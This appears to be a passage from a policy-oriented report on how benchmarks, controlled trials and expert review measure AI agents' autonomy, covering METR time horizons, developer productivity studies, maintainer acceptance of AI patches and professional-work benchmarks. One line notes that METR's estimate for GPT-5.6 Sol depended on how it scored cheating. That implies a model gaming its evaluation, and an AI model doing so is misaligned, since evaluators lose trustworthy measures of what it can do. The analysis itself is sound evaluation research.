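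Two points determine the whole curve. If β is the slope per doubling of task length, the horizon at success rate q satisfies

log₂(h₅₀ / h_q) = ln(q / (1 − q)) / β.

Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings. Dividing ln(0.8 / 0.2), which is 1.386, by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.405. The last two rows of this table come from putting higher success rates into the same formula.

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
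|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | extrapolation |

The last two rows are calculated from an assumed curve, not measured. Kwa and colleagues state that their data cannot support confident estimates at rates such as 95 percent, and the results depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the system instead had a constant chance of a fatal mistake for each minute a task takes a human, the same 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 95 percent horizon of about 6 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 73 seconds. That 99 percent horizon is more than ten times the logistic figure. Opus 4.5 also dates from 2025, and later models have much longer horizons. Still, the calculation shows that a system with a horizon of several hours can fail often on much shorter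 tasks.

At its 50 percent horizon, a system solves some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, rather than having even odds on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If the outcome of every run depended only on the system and the task's length, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83 percent did. A manager would benefit from telling the two kinds of task apart beforehand, but cannot do so from their length.

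An agent working autonomously needs a high success rate because nobody is there to catch its failures. When a person checks every result, a system that fails half the time can still be worth using, since the only loss is the time spent checking and fixing its work. If an agent does 50 short jobs a day unsupervised, 80 percent reliability leaves about ten failures a day for someone to discover later, while 99 percent leaves about one every two days. A time horizon measured at 50 percent success is more useful where an attacker can keep trying, so a threshold based on a time horizon should state a success rate that suits the harm.

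### Where the suite runs out

Estimates for the newest systems rest on very few tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could conclude only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate also depended on how METR scored cheating.

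The problem also affects shorter tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of tasks in the whole suite lack valid human times and use an expert's estimate instead. They also dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. In that range a longer task is hardly any harder for an AI system, so a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

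This mostly affects systems of the GPT-4 era, for which some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods nearly agree. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for tasks longer than those in the suite. It could flatten again, in which case the horizon would grow quickly with little gain in ability, or it could steepen, in which case the horizon would understate real progress. A legislator who set a trigger at a one-month horizon (167 working hours) would be relying on a part of the curve where METR has no tasks.

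METR has looked for signs that the method fails on more realistic work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, a novel situation or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This suggests that progress is not confined to tidy problems, but the evidence is limited. Even METR's messier tasks are scored automatically, which real work rarely is, and the researchers do not rule out slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's job.

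The time a person needs for a task predicts AI success less well in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond the original tasks because their narrow range was one of its main limitations. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad set of workplace tasks. If human time does not predict which tasks a system will fail, the fitting procedure still produces a number of hours, but that number no longer measures the length of task the system can handle.

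### Regular trends and crowded rankings

Benchmarks are most defensible as a measure of how fast AI is improving. In the original data, time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single system's horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every system's estimate together. Even a large error in the horizons themselves would change a forecast only modestly. If every horizon were ten times too long, systems would reach a given true length 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or a little under two years at the 207-day rate.

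The capability estimates of Ho and colleagues show a similar pattern, without using human times or release dates in the fit. The leading models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each system, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be more trustworthy as a measure of relative ability than of hours of work.

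The trend is regular, but its rate can change. On the enlarged suite, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the original figure. A government that had planned its reviews around a doubling every seven months would have held them too late. Still, an official who had followed any of these measures would have known that GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4 and that something stronger was coming soon. That is enough to decide when to begin closer testing, including early scrutiny of AI research automation, and this may be the best use of an aggregate index.

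Models of the same generation are much harder to rank. In the 2025 estimates, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress. Such a narrow range weakens any correlation with capability. Suppose capability and some real outcome correlate at 0.9 across all models. Among models whose capabilities vary only a fifth as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation falls to about 0.38, even though the underlying relationship is unchanged.

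### A public ranking that did not carry over

In 2025, IBM researchers ran a contest on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which AI agents look after industrial equipment such as chillers by retrieving sensor data, matching sensors to possible faults and organising maintenance. Entrants could improve the instructions for planning the work (the planning track) or the code that carried out a fixed plan (the execution track). *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered. The rank correlation between the scores entrants could see and their scores on hidden tasks was 0.69 in the planning track and −0.13 in the execution track.

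The negative figure is only weak evidence that public scores are worthless, though the retrospective concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". Only 13 of the 149 teams had execution entries in the comparison. All of them had to use the same language model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, so the entries differed only in the code around it. Each phase had 11 scenarios, so one more success raised a score by about nine points, and the 13 public scores took just five different values. The public leader fell from eight successes to five in the hidden phase, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

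Entrants of similar ability could easily produce such a result. If an agent succeeds about 55 percent of the time, its score on 11 scenarios will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the entrants' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected correlation between two such tests would be 5² / (5² + 15²), or 0.10, and 13 entrants would produce a correlation of −0.13 or lower about one time in five. This calculation is rough because every team faced the same scenarios, but it suggests that the result could occur without any flaw in the benchmark other than its small size.

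The hidden scenarios also closely resembled the public ones. For example, one public task asked for all of a machine's events in June 2020, and the matching hidden task asked for those in the first week of June. Such a change seems very unlikely to reverse the order of good and bad agents, so chance is a likelier explanation.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) are more careful about the figure in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper with the same lead organiser. They give a 95 percent interval from about −0.64 to +0.45 and call the result only suggestive, although they also count it as partial support for their argument. The interval excludes a strong positive correlation among these 13 entries. It doesn't show how well a public score would separate a weak language model from a strong one, because the contest had only one model.

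The planning results deserve more weight. Public and hidden ranks mostly agreed, but the average score fell from 54 percent in public to 43 percent in hidden testing. Selection probably explains some of the drop, because the organisers entered each team's best public attempt. A 50 percent threshold would have fallen between the two averages, so the threshold decision could have changed even if the ranking had not.

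*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that benchmark organisers rank agents by predictive validity, meaning how well their results hold up on new tasks, such as unseen scenarios of the same kind, a different type of machine, or reworded versions of the same questions. The paper cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which correlations between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Its authors commit to publishing their position as refuted if, among other conditions, rankings carry over with a correlation of 0.85 or higher in most such tests.

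This practice is useful for benchmark designers, but a capability threshold needs a broader kind of predictive validity. The paper has no data on whether agents with higher scores kept real chillers running, and even a perfect correlation between public and hidden scores would not show this, because the hidden scenarios are also part of a test.

### Which work the tests cover

Statistics across models can reflect only the kinds of work that benchmarks cover. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US government's descriptions of 1,016 occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to fields of work and skills, and human annotators agreed with about 90 percent of the matches they checked.

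Agent benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6 percent of American workers. Some other fields have few benchmark examples even though most of their work is digital. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, yet only 1.4 percent of the examples belong to it. Legal work is 70 percent digital and accounts for 0.3 percent of the examples, and architecture and engineering is 71 percent digital and accounts for 0.7 percent. They attribute the pattern to convenience, because benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

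The benchmarks are similarly unbalanced in the skills they test. They mostly exercise "getting information" and "working with computers", which the researchers weight at 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment. They almost never involve dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Many long assignments go wrong in these dealings, for instance when a client changes the goal or a colleague has not done their part.

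A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover a wider range of work. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, touches 48 percent of the fields and 59 percent of the skills in the study's classification. SWE-bench has more than ten times as many tasks but touches only 13 percent of the fields and 17 percent of the skills. An index that weights every benchmark equally will therefore lean towards programming unless its designers choose benchmarks to prevent this.

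How much this matters depends on the threshold. A regulator who fears automated hacking has good reason to want most of the evidence to come from software, and the share of Americans who work in law offices is irrelevant. But relying mostly on software evidence matters a great deal for a claim that a system can work without supervision in general, or for a definition such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation.

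Wang and colleagues also propose a measure of autonomy that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. They break the record of an agent's work into steps, use the number of steps as the task's complexity, and define the agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which it still meets a success rate that the user sets to suit the job. Success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where developers have concentrated their effort. The step counts are approximate, and when a language model compared tasks at neighbouring levels, it judged the one with more steps to be harder only 83 percent of the time. Few tasks outside computing, business and office work had more than six steps, so even a perfect score in other fields would not show that an agent could complete longer assignments.

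## Controlled experiments and expert review of AI work

Several research groups have measured outcomes that benchmarks leave out. Some let people use AI on randomly chosen tasks and timed their work, and others asked experts to judge AI work that had already passed an automatic test.

### A trial with experienced programmers

METR ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer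 could use AI for each job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. S came out at +19 percent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent. The programmers had forecast −24 percent, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent. On a job that takes two hours unaided, they would have spent about 2 hours 23 minutes and believed it was 1 hour 36. Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

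In the raw averages, jobs took 34 percent longer when programmers were allowed to use AI. Becker and colleagues reduced this to 19 percent because the jobs randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly longer, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Those forecasts predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest (the correlations with actual times were about 0.6), so the programmers mainly misjudged the benefit of AI.

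The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew the code so well that a model had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The models were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues stress that AI could still save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

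Test scores at the time did not suggest a slowdown. Leading models could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. However, the trial measured how much AI helps people, so it bears on autonomy only indirectly. A model might complete half of such jobs alone and still slow down an expert who has to check everything it writes. A tool that finishes lines of code could save a programmer a lot of time even if it couldn't complete any job alone.

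### Why the follow-up changed the design

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and including ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning programmers 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

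METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More programmers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

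Suppose AI cuts the time a programmer needs by 20 percent on half of their tasks and by 80 percent on the other half, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average time saving is 50 percent. If the programmer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 20 percent, however many tasks it includes.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Task times had also become harder to measure because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore considers its estimates a poor guide to the real effect and is changing the design. It could run shorter, better-paid experiments in which people are more likely to follow the rules, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer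 to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even more of the keenest AI users would probably decline to join.

In a progress report, METR (2026) said the new data suggested that recent models cause "material acceleration", a stronger claim than the two intervals alone can support. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and people and estimated a saving of about 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

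Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR is cautious about these answers. Its own staff, who know how wrong the programmers in the first trial were, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

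### Passing the tests and passing review

Expert review bears more directly on autonomy, because the AI system does the whole job and a person judges the result. In open-source software, a contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Most programming benchmarks replace this decision with automatic tests.

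METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from projects in the first productivity trial. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge. The table shows how often they found each kind of problem.

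| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests, so the finding that none was mergeable is weaker than it sounds. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, four in a row would still fall short about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers. The lower rows of the table are more informative, because they show that passing patches had nearly as many problems as failing ones. The automatic tests checked little besides core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a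 passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

One task shows what a test can miss. The agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one character even if the computer stores it as several. The maintainer's solution used the library's existing function for counting such characters. The agent wrote a new helper to find where each character begins and ends, and added input checks that the maintainer had left out. The maintainer's 26 tests compare outputs, so they do not measure which version fits better with the rest of the library or would be easier to maintain in five years. Kirgis and colleagues list readability, style and long-term maintainability among the things that agent benchmarks often fail to measure.

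In a larger study, METR (2026) had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and could accept a patch or request changes. The patches came from five models, ranging from the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions without telling them which ones were human-written. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, although the projects had already merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. For example, if maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

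Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. Many rejections were for poor code quality, but maintainers also found patches that broke other parts of the project or did not fix the reported problem.

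METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged success, and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The model would therefore have crossed a 30-minute threshold only when judged by the automatic tests. The individual figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

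In this study, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark gives some reason to doubt this, because it found many tests that reject correct work. If maintainers would accept some of the failed patches, the true gap is smaller. METR checked 27 tasks and found valid patches wrongly rejected on only one. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results, but METR had not chosen those tasks at random.

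A maintainer's approval does not prove that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that AI agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 changes met their standard for a real improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Of 28 merged changes with tests, 17 had tests that the old code also passed, so those tests could not show that the change had achieved anything. Human review catches faults that automatic tests miss, but some claims, such as a gain in speed, need to be measured directly.

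### Medical advice and laboratory work

Language models have long scored well on medical licensing questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether people who use the models benefit from this knowledge. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, and 1,298 UK adults had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally consult at home, usually a search engine or health website.

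When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better at choosing care than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

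In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, compared with about 95 percent when they had the full scenario, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Other correct answers were lost after the model had mentioned them. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

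Bean and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on 236 licensing questions about the same conditions with the results of its users, and found that the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent. A regulator who relied on the usual pass mark of about 60 percent would have approved most of these models for a task at which they did not help.

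A more elaborate test also failed to predict how people would perform. The researchers replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient, which some evaluators use as a cheap substitute for real users. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

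The models in this study did much better alone than with a person, but this is weak evidence for letting them work unsupervised, because in the solo test the researchers gave each model a complete written case. A system that advised patients by itself would still have to get that information from someone who does not know which symptoms matter, and the trial suggests that these models were poor at asking for it.

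Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a similar step from knowledge to practice in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers had selected for their performance on biology benchmarks. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did. The difference was not statistically significant.

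### How well the objections hold up

The most common objection to these studies is that the models are out of date. The medical trial used models from 2024, and even the newest model in the maintainer study has had several successors. Later data on programmers' productivity partly support the objection. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably become a speed-up by early 2026, although METR cannot determine the size of the speed-up. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people who use them for medical advice will do better. The laboratory trial doesn't establish what novices could do with 2026 models.

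The evidence on code review is mixed. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed METR's acceptance rates, found that a flat line fitted them better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Data on five models is far too little to support that conclusion. A flat acceptance rate can also hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. METR estimated that acceptance was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate is also fragile. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

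A newer benchmark suggests that the gap between tests and review persisted in the next generation of models. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects to define what they would merge. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met this standard on 13.4 percent of the hardest tasks. This figure is not comparable with METR's because it covers only the hardest part of a different benchmark. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then, and Hyrax is a software vendor describing another company's results. Still, the result is some evidence that a model far newer than those METR studied could fail reviewers' standards on most of a set of hard tasks.

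Small samples weaken some of the findings more than others. Only nine people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. The trial rules out a very large benefit for novices using those models, but not a moderate one. The maintainer study found a gap in all three projects, of 18, 23 and 43 points, so the existence of a gap seems well established, though its size is still uncertain. Two of the projects had only one reviewer each, so nobody can separate the project's standards from that person's taste.

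The results may also depend on which agent is used. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code written by five agents and by human programmers in real projects. It found that the agents differed more from one another than from the humans on several measures of quality and later maintenance. METR's maintainer study tested several models but used only one scaffold.

Reviewers might also be stricter with code they know a machine wrote. METR therefore didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from, though some may have guessed from the style or recognised a human solution from their own project. Other features of the study favoured the AI systems. For example, METR asked reviewers to ignore whether a patch came with proper tests, although all four passing patches in its 2025 comparison had too few. METR found no sign that reviewers became harsher as they saw more attempts at the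 same task. Reviewers were also strict with human code, rejecting about a third of the human solutions. Bias against machines could explain part of the remaining gap, but not the patches that broke other code or left the original problem unfixed.

The agents in METR's study also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. But even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half of their test scores.

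Records from real projects suggest that revision would make some rejected work acceptable, but not all of it. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 proposed fixes by five coding agents. Maintainers merged many but closed or left open a substantial share. Common reasons were failing tests and incomplete fixes, which an agent might well correct on another try. Other fixes went unmerged because of timing or how the project was run, which an agent could do little about.

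The study's lack of human feedback is not a flaw for setting an autonomy threshold, because a test that let a maintainer point out each mistake would overstate what the system can do alone. However, a fair test of autonomy should let the system use feedback it can get for itself. An agent that runs the project's formatting checks, reads its contribution rules and revises its own patch before submitting it is still working autonomously.

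## Real work and deployed agents: paid projects, open-ended trials, usage records and incidents

Most paid work has no equivalent of the tests a maintainer can run on a software patch, and the client decides whether to accept it. Since October 2025, researchers have published three benchmarks built on professional work of this kind, from animation to corporate law. All three resemble real jobs much more closely than exams do, but none has an agent work for an actual client.

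### Three samples of professional work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $630.

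Three evaluators compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly all the early submissions were failures. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 percent of submissions at random would agree 94.2 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers did recheck every apparent success, where a mistake would have mattered most.

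OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations. It includes 44 well-paid ones that people do mainly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. To grade the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and the rest by models, and spend more than an hour on each comparison. Some graders may still have recognised a model by its style, and Grok occasionally named itself.

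Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, built the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) from staged client projects. Teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out each project for five to ten days, with one of them playing the client. The projects produced emails, spreadsheets and drafts, averaging 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by searching those files, such as deciding whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. An AI model grades each answer against a checklist of about four items, and the answer must satisfy all of them. The AI grader agreed with human experts on 98.5 percent of the 747 judgments that were checked.

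| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Professionals' own work | Staged client projects |
| Typical output | Video, images, audio, 3D models | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Three human evaluators | Experts in the occupation | AI model with an expert checklist |
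| Best score at launch | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) |
| Later top score | 15.8% (July 2026) | 83.0% (March 2026) | 82.4% (autumn 2026) |

The last two rows record different things in each column. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval scores compare an agent's work with one person's, while an APEX-Agents score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent met every item. Mercor also let its experts try draft tasks on leading models and then make the tasks harder, which partly explains the low launch score.

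### Why the same model scored 39 percent and 2 percent

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in the autumn of 2025, had a win rate of 39 percent against professionals on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index it had an automation rate of 1.7 percent, or four projects out of 240. An official who saw only one of these results could have concluded either that AI was about to take over much of office work or that this was years away, depending on which one it was.

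Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the three benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, and find several differences that help to explain this. The most important is probably the kind of output. Remote Labor Index projects had to produce something an evaluator could look at or listen to, so they lean heavily towards design, video and 3D modelling, where language models are weak. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing. The early results on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation, since the few successes included report writing, interactive charts, logos and simple audio editing. The failures were often very basic. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent of submissions.

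Project length does not seem to explain the Remote Labor Index results, even though its projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks and models did worse on longer GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* sorted the projects by human working time and found that the success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. These systems still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore declined to calculate a time horizon from these results.

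Some of the gap came from the test setup. In the first round, agents had an hour per project and little specialised software, according to Brand and Burnham. Photoshop and a common 3D design program do not run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. After the organisers extended the time limit and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4 percent of projects, so better software alone would not have closed the gap between the two benchmarks.

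GDPval scores also depend on instructions and tools. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15 to 97 percent. Its win rate rose by five percentage points with this instruction and some changes to the scaffold.

Human freelancers would probably score below 100 percent on both benchmarks, because each tests whether work is at least as good as one particular person's. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same project, evaluators would presumably prefer each version about equally often. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would pass, though METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of human solutions that their projects had already merged. Freelancers who sell a sample of their past work may also choose one of their better pieces, which would raise the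 standard.

Models have since outscored the professionals on GDPval. By February 2026, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60 percent of comparisons and the professional's in 26 percent, and called 14 percent a tie. In March, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.4, had won or tied in 83.0 percent of comparisons. Brand and Burnham argued in February that high scores would not mean a model could replace these professionals, because GDPval leaves out much of their work.

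### What the person who writes the task has already done

In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one set of written instructions and submits one set of results. A freelancer or an analyst usually has to ask what the client wants, show a draft and respond to objections. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also include little irrelevant material, so the agent does not have to work out which files matter. Brand and Burnham conclude that progress on these benchmarks should correlate with real usefulness, but that even very high scores would not imply that AI could do these jobs from start to finish. They expect workers to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

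Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this objection. They cut GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. Graders found GPT-5's work worse with the shorter instructions, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its results are not directly comparable with the main ones.

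The Remote Labor Index leaves out even more. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work and excluded any that needed physical labour, a long wait for results, or output that their evaluation website could not display. They also dropped projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. The final set covers 23 categories. They accept that a system with an automation rate of 100 percent could still do worse than people at the excluded work.

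APEX-Agents is closer to an ordinary office in one respect, because its folders contain duplicates, half-finished drafts and files about unrelated clients. Brand and Burnham cannot say how realistic this invented clutter is. Agents often handled it inconsistently. Mercor (2026) found that a model would sometimes search the messages for a missing figure in one run but not look for it at all in another.

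Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task, which makes it possible to separate ability from reliability. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model at launch, passed 24.0 percent of single attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 13.4 percent of tasks and at least one on 36.7 percent, so it failed nearly two-thirds of tasks every time. If it had the same 24 percent chance on every task, it would pass all eight attempts on only about one task in 90,000, so its chance of success must have varied widely between tasks. Someone who hands over work without checking it needs to know which tasks the agent can do dependably, and the overall score does not identify them.

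### The cost of checking

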